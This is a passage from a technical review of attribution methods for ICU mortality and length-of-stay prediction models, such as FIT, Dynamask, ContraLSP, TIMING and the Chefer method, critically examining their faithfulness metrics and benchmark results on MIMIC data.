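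In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, and every measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. For a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) on the raw item numbers, the AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 for mortality and 0.10 for stays over three days. With the old and new numbers merged into clinical concepts, the falls were 0.06 and 0.03. An explanation of the raw model would also depend on the record system, since an attribution to item 211 concerns heart rate only before 2008. The model could also use the presence of that item as a rough indication of when the patient was in hospital.

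Merging item numbers corrects for a change of software but not for changes in medicine or management. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) trained models on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later periods. By 2017–2019, a recurrent network's AUROC for predicting stays of three days or more had fallen from 0.661 to 0.564, which is not much better than chance. Its AUROC for death in the ICU rose slightly, from 0.745 to 0.777. Logistic regression also got worse at predicting length of stay (0.620 to 0.549) but barely changed on mortality. A likely reason is that the signs of dying change less over a decade than the rules for discharging patients, though the study did not test this. An explanation of a length-of-stay model may therefore go out of date sooner than an explanation of a mortality model.

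### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Most newer benchmarks replace MIMIC-III with MIMIC-IV and use it alongside eICU. CriticalWindow-24, the benchmark in *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion*, uses data from the first 24 hours to predict death in hospital for 65,366 admissions in MIMIC-IV and 157,883 in eICU. The shorter window suits early prediction better. The benchmark's inputs include ready-made severity scores such as APACHE, and an attribution to one of those scores would not show a physician what had raised it.

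*SurvBench* (2025) prepares four databases, including MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss HiRID, for survival analysis, which models the time until an event and allows for patients in whom the event is never observed. HiRID, whose variables include lactate, has a reading every two to five minutes, so hourly binning would discard most of the readings. YAIB (Yet Another ICU Benchmark), a software package, offers five standard tasks across several databases and adds another version of the length-of-stay task, an hourly prediction within seven days.

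Recent papers still use the older recipe. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) takes its MIMIC-III cohort and test set from Harutyunyan and colleagues and drops patients without clinical notes. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) uses 17 benchmark variables with masks, on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Both papers also give the model the text of clinical notes, so the invented patient's lactate could reach the model if a nurse or doctor had written it in a note.

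## Testing attribution methods on 48-hour mortality prediction

In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used MIMIC-III to test the faithfulness of their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), by replacing the inputs it ranked highest. A series of later papers tested newer methods on the same patients and variables, and nearly every one reports that its own method does best.

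### The shared test

Tonekaboni and colleagues use 48 hours of data from adult ICU stays. Their 31 variables are age, sex, ethnicity, eight vital signs (they count glucose as one) and 20 laboratory tests. The tests include lactate, which is not in the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues. They average the readings within each hour, fill missing vital signs with a mean and carry laboratory results forward. They drop patients who are missing a variable entirely, which leaves 22,988 admissions. This presumably biases the cohort toward patients whose clinicians ordered a full set of tests.

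In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) predict death in hospital with a small recurrent network, which has one layer of 200 gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM). Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the outcome as death within the next 48 hours, and their own network had an AUROC of 0.79. That network is not very good, but its accuracy matters little in a test of faithfulness.

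Each patient's record contains 31 × 48 = 1,488 numbers. An attribution method scores each one, the researcher replaces the highest-scoring 20% (298 numbers), and the model makes a new prediction.

### From FIT to ContraLSP

FIT asks how much of the change in a prediction at hour $t$ one new observation can account for:

$$I(x_{i,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{i,t})\bigr).$$

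KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the invented patient's predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30 at hour 4, when the first blood results arrive. The first term is then 0.154. If the predicted risk would have been 0.25 with lactate as the only new result, the second term is 0.006. Lactate's score is 0.147, which is nearly all of the first term.

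The 0.25 is hard to compute because the network needs a value for every variable. FIT trains a second network to generate plausible values for the other variables, given the patient's history and the new lactate, and averages the model's predictions over many samples. The formula credits an observation only for a change in the prediction in the hour the observation arrives, so if a high lactate changes the prediction six hours later, lactate gets no credit for that change.

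Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, find the important inputs by optimisation. Their method, Dynamask, gives each input a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. (These masks have nothing to do with the missingness masks in the benchmark data.) An input with $m=1$ keeps its value, and one with $m=0$ gets a replacement built from the same variable in neighbouring hours. In one version this is a moving average $\mu$:

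$$x_{t,i} \;\to\; m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}.$$

The algorithm then adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M).$$

The first term grows when the masked record gives a different prediction from the original. The second pushes a chosen fraction $a$ of the mask values toward 1 and the rest toward 0. The third penalises jumps in the mask values from one hour to the next. A user can try several values of $a$ and keep the smallest one whose mask still reproduces the prediction closely enough.

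The moving average works poorly on carried-forward data. If lactate stays at 4.0 for twelve hours, its average in the middle of that stretch is also 4.0. The mask can then drop those hours without changing the model's prediction, even if the model relies heavily on them.

In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) argued that fixed replacements came from work on static data and had little justification for time series. His method, ExtrMask, learns the replacement values together with the mask. According to *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), this lets the replacements depend on the whole series, while Dynamask's local averages do not capture longer patterns.

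Liu and colleagues objected that a learned replacement can stay so close to the original value that it still carries the information the mask is supposed to remove. Their method, ContraLSP, also learns both the mask and the replacement, but it sorts the replacement series for different patients into two clusters and pulls each series toward the opposite cluster. If a patient resembles the sicker group, the replacement should therefore look more like data from the healthier group. The clustering does not use the patients' outcomes or the model's predictions, and Liu and colleagues concede that the resulting contrast may be too weak. ContraLSP also pushes most mask values to exactly 0 or 1.

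All four methods give unsigned scores, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### The scores

Tonekaboni and colleagues measured how far the model's AUROC fell after they replaced the observations each method ranked highest. Replacing 50 observations per patient lowered it by 0.133 for FIT, 0.095 for occlusion and 0.056 for integrated gradients. They included only patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the 48 hours, an unusual group. On a second task, predicting the use of ventilators and blood-pressure drugs, integrated gradients and several other methods beat FIT.

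The fall in AUROC used to measure an explanation's faithfulness depends on which patients died, although faithfulness itself does not. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out that if the model relies on a spurious correlation, removing the inputs involved can improve its predictions. An explanation that correctly identified those inputs would then score badly.

The later papers therefore compare the model's predictions before and after the replacement. Let $F_c(x)$ be the predicted probability of class $c$, where $c$ is the class (death or survival) that the model considers more likely for the full record $x$. Let $x^{-K}$ be the record with the top $K$ inputs replaced, and $x^{+K}$ the record with only those inputs kept. Liu and colleagues define their scores in words, which amount to the following averages over patients:

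$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = F_c(x) - F_c(x^{-K}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = F_c(x) - F_c(x^{+K}),$$

$$\text{Cross-entropy} = -\sum_{j} F_j(x)\,\log F_j(x^{-K}).$$

A good attribution method should have high comprehensiveness and cross-entropy and low sufficiency. It should also have low accuracy, which is the share of patients whose predicted class stays the same after the replacement.

### How opposite effects cancel

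Jang and colleagues argue that these scores share the flaw of replacing all the top inputs at once. For example, a hypothetical model with four inputs might predict a 0.55 risk of death when all four are at their average. In one patient, a high lactate adds 0.20, a low blood urea (a sign of working kidneys) subtracts 0.20, a fast heart rate adds 0.05 and a low temperature adds 0.04, so the predicted risk is 0.64.

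A correct attribution ranks lactate and urea at the top. Replacing both with their averages removes +0.20 and −0.20, so the prediction stays at 0.64. A wrong attribution that ranks heart rate and temperature at the top lowers the prediction to 0.55, and scores better on all of the older measures that compare probabilities:

| Score, with two inputs replaced | Correct ranking | Wrong ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
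| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy (higher is better) | 0.653 | 0.670 |
| Cumulative prediction difference (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The last row is the score that Jang and colleagues propose instead. It replaces the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up every movement of the prediction:

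$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\lVert F(x^{-k}) - F(x^{-(k+1)}) \bigr\rVert_1 .$$

With the correct ranking, replacing lactate lowers the predicted risk of death from 0.64 to 0.44, and then replacing urea returns it to 0.64. These changes add up to 0.40. The formula also counts the equal changes in the probability of survival, so the CPD is 0.80. A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), measures the changes when the lowest-ranked inputs are replaced first, and should be small.

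Jang and colleagues provide good evidence that cancellation happens on MIMIC-III. They calculated integrated gradients once, then sorted the attributions in two ways. When they sorted by absolute size and replaced the top 10% of inputs, 97.4% of predictions kept their class. When they sorted from most positive to most negative, only 85.5% did. This lower figure beat ExtrMask (93.0%) and ContraLSP (98.1%), even though integrated gradients dates from 2017. Because the attributions were the same both times, these percentages mostly measured whether the replaced inputs pushed the prediction in the same direction.

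CPD can also mislead. Jang and colleagues warn that a method could inflate its score by alternating between positive and negative inputs, and they ask that methods not use signs to order the inputs. CPD also measures the total movement in the prediction, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on the inputs. If a network reacts sharply to any sudden change in a series, CPD will be high for whichever inputs create such changes when replaced.

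### What TIMING changes in integrated gradients

TIMING (Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients) modifies integrated gradients, which moves all inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's values. Jang and colleagues see two problems with this in time series. First, every hour's values shrink toward zero by the same proportion, so the pattern over time stays the same along the whole path, and the method never measures how the model responds when that pattern breaks. Second, the shrunken records may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the gradients there may mean little.

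Their solution is to leave part of the record at its real values. Let $M$ be a grid with a 1 for each input that moves along the path and a 0 for each input that stays fixed. With a baseline of zero, the attribution for one grid is

$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M) = x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\bigl(\alpha (M\odot x) + (1-M)\odot x\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. TIMING averages this over random grids in which the input in question moves:

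$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\bigl[\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M)\,\big|\,M_{t,d}=1\bigr].$$

The fixed inputs come in segments, each a run of consecutive hours of one variable. By default there are 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. They overlap, so by a rough count 60% of the record stays fixed at any time. To save computation, the program draws one new grid for each step along the path instead of repeating the whole integral for every grid. An explanation takes about 0.04 seconds per patient.

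The two-input model from the introduction to attributions shows the effect on the scores. Integrated gradients gave lactate 0.18 and blood pressure 0.09 when both inputs moved. If blood pressure stays at the patient's value of 55 and only lactate moves, lactate gets 0.22, the same as with occlusion. If lactate stays fixed instead, blood pressure gets 0.17. If each input stays fixed half the time, the averages are 0.20 for lactate and 0.13 for blood pressure. On this model, the random version of the method therefore gives scores halfway between those of integrated gradients and occlusion.

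These two scores add up to 0.33, although the prediction rose by only 0.27. With integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in the prediction, a property called completeness. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING gives up this property. A clinician therefore can't read a TIMING score as the percentage points of risk an input added.

### The MIMIC-III results

Jang and colleagues ran 14 methods on the shared test, with zero as the replacement value. They used 32 variables because they restored a laboratory test that the original code had dropped by accident. These are the results for the main methods (GradSHAP is an approximation of Shapley values that uses gradients):

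| Method | CPD, 50 inputs | Accuracy, 20% | Cross-entropy, 20% | Sufficiency, 20% | Comprehensiveness, 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.991 | 0.103 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.974 | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| ExtrMask | 0.204 | 0.932 | 0.485 | −0.084 | 0.234 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.921 | 0.301 | −0.071 | 0.127 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
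| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.974 | 0.132 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.975 | 0.136 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Of the 14 methods, ContraLSP scores best on accuracy and worst on CPD. ExtrMask scores best on the other three older metrics. TIMING scores best on CPD but is unremarkable on the other metrics.

Jang and colleagues attribute the reversal to cancellation: they argue that the learned masks give no importance to inputs that push against the prediction, so the top-ranked inputs all push the same way. This fits the experiment with the two sort orders. Tied scores may also contribute, though Jang and colleagues do not test this. ContraLSP sets many mask values to exactly 1, and if several hundred inputs share the top score, the choice of which 50 CPD replaces first is arbitrary. In a test on a convolutional network, replacing ContraLSP's top 20% changed the predicted class of 42%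 of patients, so the method had clearly found inputs that matter to that network as a group, yet its CPD was again the lowest.

The negative sufficiency scores are odd too. A value of −0.084 means the model is more confident in its prediction when given only the top 20% of inputs than when given the full record. An explanation that accurately reproduced the prediction would score zero. ExtrMask's −0.084 counts as a better result than TIMING's 0.002, although it is much further from the original prediction.

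Results for the same method also vary between papers. Liu and colleagues replaced 20% with zeros and found a comprehensiveness of 0.174 for ContraLSP and 0.108 for ExtrMask. Jang and colleagues found 0.127 and 0.234, reversing the order. Their data preparation differs slightly (one more variable and a constant for missing values), and both teams trained their own networks. If such small changes can reverse the order of the two leading methods, a difference of that size in a single paper is weak evidence that one is better.

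TIMING's lead over ordinary integrated gradients on CPD is smaller still, at 0.366 against 0.342, with standard errors of 0.021. Of the twelve settings Jang and colleagues tried for the number and length of segments, their default scored highest and the worst scored 0.345. There is stronger evidence that gradient methods as a group do far better on CPD than FIT, Dynamask and ContraLSP.

### The replacement value

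Each paper replaces inputs differently. The invented patient's lactate at hour 10 is 4.0, carried forward from the sample in hour 4. Tonekaboni and colleagues replace a value with the previous one, which is also 4.0 here, so nothing changes. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the patient's own average over the 48 hours, about 2.6. Liu and colleagues report results for both the patient's average and zero, which is the average over all patients because the data preparation rescales every variable to a mean of zero.

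Replacing a feature's values with the patient's own average changes little when the feature is stable. If a patient's lactate is 6 throughout, the average is also 6, so the test can't detect that the model relies on lactate. Age, sex and ethnicity don't change within 48 hours, so the test leaves them unaltered. The model might depend heavily on age, but correctly ranking age first would not improve an attribution's score.

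The scores reflect this. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that replacing the top inputs with the patient's average rarely changed the predicted class. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, ContraLSP's comprehensiveness was 0.024 with averages and 0.174 with zeros. ContraLSP and ExtrMask led both times, but some of the weaker methods changed places. Jang and colleagues give the CPD for both replacements, with 10% of the inputs replaced:

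| Method | Patient's average | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TIMING | 0.250 | 0.597 |
| GradSHAP | 0.250 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.243 | 0.549 |
| ExtrMask | 0.154 | 0.305 |
| ContraLSP | 0.048 | 0.051 |

TIMING's lead over GradSHAP disappears when inputs are replaced with averages rather than zeros. TIMING and integrated gradients both calculate their scores against a baseline of zero, so replacing inputs with zeros tests them on the same comparison. This may explain part of their advantage in the right-hand column.

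### Records that no patient could have

A more basic objection is that a record with some inputs replaced is unlike any real patient's. Suppose the invented patient has a systolic pressure of 75, a diastolic pressure of 45 and a mean pressure of 55, and the test replaces only the diastolic value with a cohort average of 60. The diastolic pressure is then higher than the mean, which is physically impossible. Replacing a single hour of a steady series produces a spike that a nurse would not have charted. The network was not trained on such data, so its prediction may change because the record is strange rather than because the original value was important.

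Most of the methods try to avoid this when they calculate their attributions. FIT generates plausible values, Dynamask uses values from neighbouring hours, ExtrMask and ContraLSP learn replacements, and TIMING leaves much of the record unchanged. The choice of replacement values made a large difference to FIT in a synthetic test by Tonekaboni and colleagues. FIT's AUROC for finding the important inputs was 0.72 with the trained generator, 0.53 when it carried the last value forward, and 0.48 when it used means.

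None of this makes the test itself more realistic, because the papers still score every method by replacing inputs with previous values, averages or zeros. Although all methods face the same unrealistic records, the test favours some over others, since a method does better when the test removes inputs in the same way that it does. CPD partly addresses the lack of realism because its first steps change only a few numbers, so those records are still close to the real one, though much less so by the fiftieth replacement.

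A realistic replacement also has a drawback, which is that it may still reveal the original value. If lactate, pH and blood pressure all indicate shock, a good generator will infer a high lactate from the other two, and replacing lactate will barely change the record. Liu and colleagues measured how far different replacements moved two synthetic datasets from their original distribution, but did not do this for MIMIC-III. On one of the synthetic datasets, the KL divergence was 0.073 for averages, 0.052 for zeros, 0.039 for ContraLSP's replacements and 0.022 for ExtrMask's. They see ExtrMask's low divergence as both a strength and a weakness because of this risk of revealing the original value.

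*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much the choice of replacement matters, though it uses other data. It tested explanations on heart-tracing (ECG), industrial-sensor and synthetic data, first with realistic replacements from a generator and then with cruder ones. Its faithfulness score is the correlation between the importance a method gives to a stretch of the signal and the model's response when that stretch is replaced. On one synthetic dataset, the paper's own generator-based method scored 0.87 with realistic replacements and −0.18 with crude ones. Integrated gradients scored −0.29 and 0.57, so the two tests ranked the methods in opposite order.

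The two removal tests disagreed less on the ECG data. Their method led clearly with realistic removal (0.83 against 0.52 for integrated gradients) and was slightly behind with crude removal (0.37 against 0.43). They also checked the generator directly and found its uncertainty badly calibrated, so the realistic test is not neutral either. Reporting both results, as they do, would be an easy improvement to the MIMIC-III test. Researchers can also retrain the model on the altered records so that these no longer fall outside its training data, but the explanation then applies to a different model.

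Although gradient methods have been found to do well, most researchers still build other kinds of methods. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking as the dominant approach for time series, and learned masks as more successful than adaptations of LIME and SHAP.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Most of these papers also test their methods on artificial data.

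Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested the methods on a formula instead of a trained network. Its output is the sum of the squares of a few chosen inputs, so the inputs that matter are known. All the methods had a precision near 1, meaning that nearly all the inputs they ranked highest were among the chosen ones. Recall, the share of the chosen inputs that a method finds, was 0.58 for Dynamask and 0.14 for integrated gradients.

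Integrated gradients does poorly here because of how the test defines the correct answer. With a baseline of zero, it gives each chosen input a score of $x^2$, which is what that input adds to the output. The answer key, however, marks every chosen input as equally important, even one whose value is almost zero. The test therefore measures whether a method can separate used inputs from unused ones, not how much each input contributed, which is what an attribution is supposed to measure.

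The next step up is a network trained on artificial data. In the State data of Tonekaboni and colleagues, a hidden state switches between two values and determines which of three variables affects the label. They count a variable as important only at the moment when the state changes. On this definition, FIT had an AUROC of 0.80 and integrated gradients 0.57, not much better than guessing. Crabbé and van der Schaar objected that the variable selected by the state affects the label at every time step, so they counted it as important at every step. Integrated gradients then reached 0.91, second only to Dynamask at 0.93, while FIT reached at most 0.85. Both definitions are defensible, since the first concerns what changed the prediction and the second what the prediction depends on.

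Jang and colleagues point out that even a perfect key describes the data, not the network. If a network learns a shortcut, a faithful explanation of the network will disagree with the key. On another synthetic dataset, Switch-Feature, ContraLSP had a recall of 0.85 and TIMING only 0.43, but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 against 0.158). Either the network had not learned the intended rule or CPD measures something other than finding the right inputs, and the experiment can't show which.

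Synthetic tests are most useful for catching a method that fails on an easy problem. They are weak evidence of how a method will perform on ICU records, where variables duplicate each other and most laboratory values are copies of earlier ones. In the State data, each state may not even depend on the one before, since the transition probabilities that Liu and colleagues and Jang and colleagues print are the same for every current state.

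### Lactate as evidence

Jang and colleagues also compare TIMING's attributions with medical knowledge. They show the attributions for two patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, with risks of 0.625 and 0.898. Lactate stands out in both, and they cite studies that link high lactate to mortality.

Lactate is linked to mortality, but two patients are thin evidence for TIMING. The test set has several thousand patients, and Jang and colleagues do not report how often lactate ranks first among all those predicted to die, or among those predicted to live. For one of the two patients, they also show results from other methods, and integrated gradients, GradSHAP and DeepLIFT (another gradient-based method) highlight lactate too. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer TIMING to integrated gradients, the method it modifies. Jang and colleagues consider it a weakness that the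 unsigned methods did not clearly highlight lactate, but that follows only if the model relied on lactate.

One check is to replace lactate alone in every patient predicted to die, which would show whether the model depends on it. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed groups of variables in a similar test, and found that removing lactate and five other laboratory tests together lowered the AUROC by only 0.007. They used a different model, and carrying values forward is a weak form of removal, so this result does not refute the claim that lactate dominates, but it does not support it either. A second check is to scramble the network's weights step by step and see whether the explanation changes. FIT passed this check when Tonekaboni and colleagues ran it. If lactate still ranked first in a scrambled network, the attribution would reflect the data and not the model.

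For the two patients predicted to survive, Jang and colleagues say that the attributions match known patterns, including that lower blood pressure promotes stability. They cite a trial and a meta-analysis on lowering blood pressure, but neither concerns intensive care. In an ICU, low blood pressure is a classic sign of shock and raises a patient's severity score. If it really does lower the model's predicted risk of death, a physician should want to know whether the model has learned something wrong.

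## Comparing explanation methods across tasks and model types

Fan and colleagues compared six existing explanation methods, none of them their own, on three types of model and three MIMIC-IV tasks. They wanted to know whether attention makes a model easier to explain, and whether a method that works on one task also works on another. They ran the study in PyHealth, an open-source toolkit that several of them work on. The toolkit covers more than 15 datasets and 25 models, according to *PyHealth 2.0* (2026).

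### Nine combinations of model and task

The tasks are to predict in-hospital mortality, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. For DKA, the model is given only admissions before the patient's first episode. PyHealth divides length of stay into ten categories: under a day, one for each day from one to seven, one to two weeks, and more than two weeks. The inputs are diagnosis and procedure codes, laboratory results and the time intervals between them.

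Most of the data come from outside intensive care. The mortality task has 137,778 patients and the length-of-stay task has 220,853 samples, each more than twice the number in the ICU part of MIMIC-IV. The results therefore apply to hospital patients in general.

Fan and colleagues trained three models on each task: StageNet, a recurrent network; a Transformer, which relies on attention instead of recurrence; and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. Comparing StageNet with StageAttn is a fairly direct test of what attention contributes.

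| Model | Mortality, AUROC | DKA, AUROC | DKA, F1 | Length of stay, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StageNet | 0.958 | 0.860 | 0.168 | 59% |
| StageAttn | 0.944 | 0.845 | 0.057 | 58% |
| Transformer | 0.949 | 0.840 | 0.094 | 24% |

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases that the model detects, and a perfect score is 1. The diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) models are more than 99% accurate only because DKA is rare. They miss most cases or raise mostly false alarms.

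For each task, the team explained about 1,000 randomly selected samples, because LIME and Kernel SHAP were too slow for more.

### How DeepLIFT, GIM and the Chefer method work

Besides integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, the study includes three methods that work inside the network.

DeepLIFT runs the network on the patient's data and on a baseline, then compares each neuron's activity in the two runs. Suppose a neuron's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline input is 0 and the patient's input is 3, the slope at the patient's input is zero, so a plain gradient would attribute nothing to the input. DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, which is 1/3. Multiplying this by the input change of 3 accounts for the full rise of 1. DeepLIFT repeats this step layer by layer back to the network's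 inputs. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than integrated gradients, but two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different attributions.

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) addresses a problem with attention that Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call self-repair. An attention layer gives each position in a sequence a score $a_j$, converts the scores into weights $s_j$ that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and takes a weighted average of the information at each position. Suppose two admissions contain the same information and have a weight of 0.5 each. If the score of one drops, its weight shifts to the other and the output stays the same, so each admission looks unimportant by itself. The gradient shows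 why:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

where $z$ is the model's output and $g_k$ is its sensitivity to weight $k$. When the positions with large weights all have the same $g$, the differences are zero and almost nothing is left.

GIM recalculates the weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even, and uses the recalculated weights only for the gradient. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063 at a temperature of 2, which Fan and colleagues used. If the third position contains different information, the gradient for the first rises from about 0.005 to 0.03, ignoring a constant factor. GIM also makes two smaller corrections, one for layers that rescale their inputs and one for double counting when two multiplied quantities depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues developed and tested GIM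 on language models.

The third method comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, who argued that attention weights alone make a poor explanation. The weights ignore the rest of the network and do not separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. The version in PyHealth multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the layer's parallel attention "heads". With $A$ as the attention weights and $R$ as a table of relevance scores that starts as the identity matrix, each layer updates the table as

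$$R \leftarrow R + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\bigr]\,R .$$

For example, a layer might give three admissions attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with gradients of 0.1, 0.5 and −0.4. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and −0.04, so the second admission ranks first even though the first has the largest attention weight. The method needs attention layers, so it works on the Transformer and StageAttn but not on StageNet. This gives it six pairings of model and task, compared with nine for the other methods.

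### Which methods won

Fan and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the change in a prediction when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and sufficiency, the change when only those inputs are kept. They multiplied comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, and the method with the higher product won each pairing. They used a random ranking of the inputs as a baseline.

| Method | Beat random | Beat integrated gradients | Beat SHAP | Beat LIME |
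| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – |

The most useful result is probably that LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random rankings in three of nine pairings. The team attributes DeepLIFT's three losses, all on models with attention, to self-repair. But GIM, which corrects for self-repair, also did worse than random rankings twice. It ranked first only on a model without attention, where it is practically the same as multiplying each input by its gradient. The team suggests GIM may need much larger Transformers.

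The evidence that the Chefer method is better than integrated gradients is weak. If the two were equally good, the Chefer method would still win at least four of six comparisons by chance about a third of the time. If integrated gradients were no better than the random baseline, it would win all nine of their comparisons by chance only once in 512 times. These odds are rough because the comparisons share patients and models.

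Fan and colleagues recommend adding attention layers to recurrent models because StageAttn predicts about as well as StageNet and can be explained with the Chefer method. This is reasonable for mortality and length of stay, but for DKA, StageAttn's F1 is a third of StageNet's. Attention also appears to make DeepLIFT unreliable, so adding it helps only people who choose the right explanation method.

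### Running times

Explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which implies about 41 hours. The Chefer method was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which implies under three hours. Fan and colleagues call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this kind of task and advise against them.

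SHAP is fast enough for some uses. Its 300 hours of computation come to about eight seconds per patient, which is a short wait for a physician who wants one explanation, and a hospital could divide the work among several computers. Speed matters more for auditing a model on its whole patient population or updating explanations every hour.

LIME may also have done poorly because the study gave it only 200 altered copies of each record. For a record with more than 200 inputs, LIME's regression has more coefficients to estimate than data points. More copies might improve the explanations but would make LIME even slower.

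### The Transformer that could not predict length of stay

The Chefer method did badly only on the Transformer for length of stay. It lost once each to DeepLIFT, SHAP and LIME (the weakest method overall), presumably all on this model, which Fan and colleagues name as its only exception. It outperformed all three on StageAttn, which had the same task, so the difference comes from the model rather than the task.

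The team attributes this to poor training of the Transformer, as its accuracy of 24% suggests. That can't fully explain the result, because the Chefer method lost to integrated gradients in two pairings and the Transformer accounts for at most one. Poor training does affect the scores, though. Comprehensiveness measures a fall in probability, so it can't exceed the probability the model started with. If a model spreads its predictions over ten categories and gives the top one 0.25, the score can be at most 0.25, compared with 0.60 for a model that gives its top category 0.60. The differences between methods therefore shrink, and chance has more influence on which method scores higher.

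An explanation method should be faithful to inaccurate models too, because they also use their inputs. Someone auditing a model before a hospital adopts it needs explanations most when the model is bad, so a method that is faithful only to good models would fail when it is most needed. With a single bad model, it is impossible to tell whether the low accuracy, the architecture or chance caused the change in ranking. Training several versions of StageAttn to different levels of accuracy and explaining each would help separate these causes.

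### What counts as a win

A method can win by any margin, and different results can give the same combined score. A comprehensiveness of 0.40 with a sufficiency of 0.10 gives 0.36, and so does 0.45 with 0.20. The score is also unreliable when comprehensiveness is negative, meaning that removing the top inputs made the model more confident. At a comprehensiveness of −0.02, raising sufficiency from 0.10 to 0.50 makes the explanation worse but raises the score from −0.018 to −0.010.

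PyHealth also seems to favour the Chefer method. It removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the inputs, normally by setting them to zero, and averages the results. When several inputs tie at the cutoff, it removes all of them. Ties are common for the Chefer method when codes are grouped by admission, because the method produces one score per admission and PyHealth copies it to every code in that admission.

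For a patient with two admissions of ten codes each, the program removes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 codes at the five levels if a method scores every code differently. For the Chefer method, which copies one score to every code in an admission, it removes ten codes at every level. Removing more inputs usually changes the prediction more, and keeping more inputs preserves it better, so both scores improve. If Fan and colleagues ran the same code, this may explain some of the Chefer method's lead. Scoring all methods with equal numbers of removed inputs would show whether it does. The copying also means the explanation can identify an important admission but not which diagnosis within it mattered.

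The same code ranks diagnosis codes and laboratory values separately and removes the same percentage of each, so the test can't detect an explanation that is wrong about which of the two mattered more.

The study used a thousand samples per task, but far fewer may be useful. PyHealth has an option to exclude yes/no predictions with a probability below 0.5, and the study does not report whether this option was used. If it was, the models' accuracy and F1 imply that at most about 80 of the 1,000 patients counted for mortality, and at most about five for DKA. If it was not, nearly all the DKA explanations concern why a patient will not develop DKA, which is not what a clinician would want to know.

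### Removing inputs and retraining

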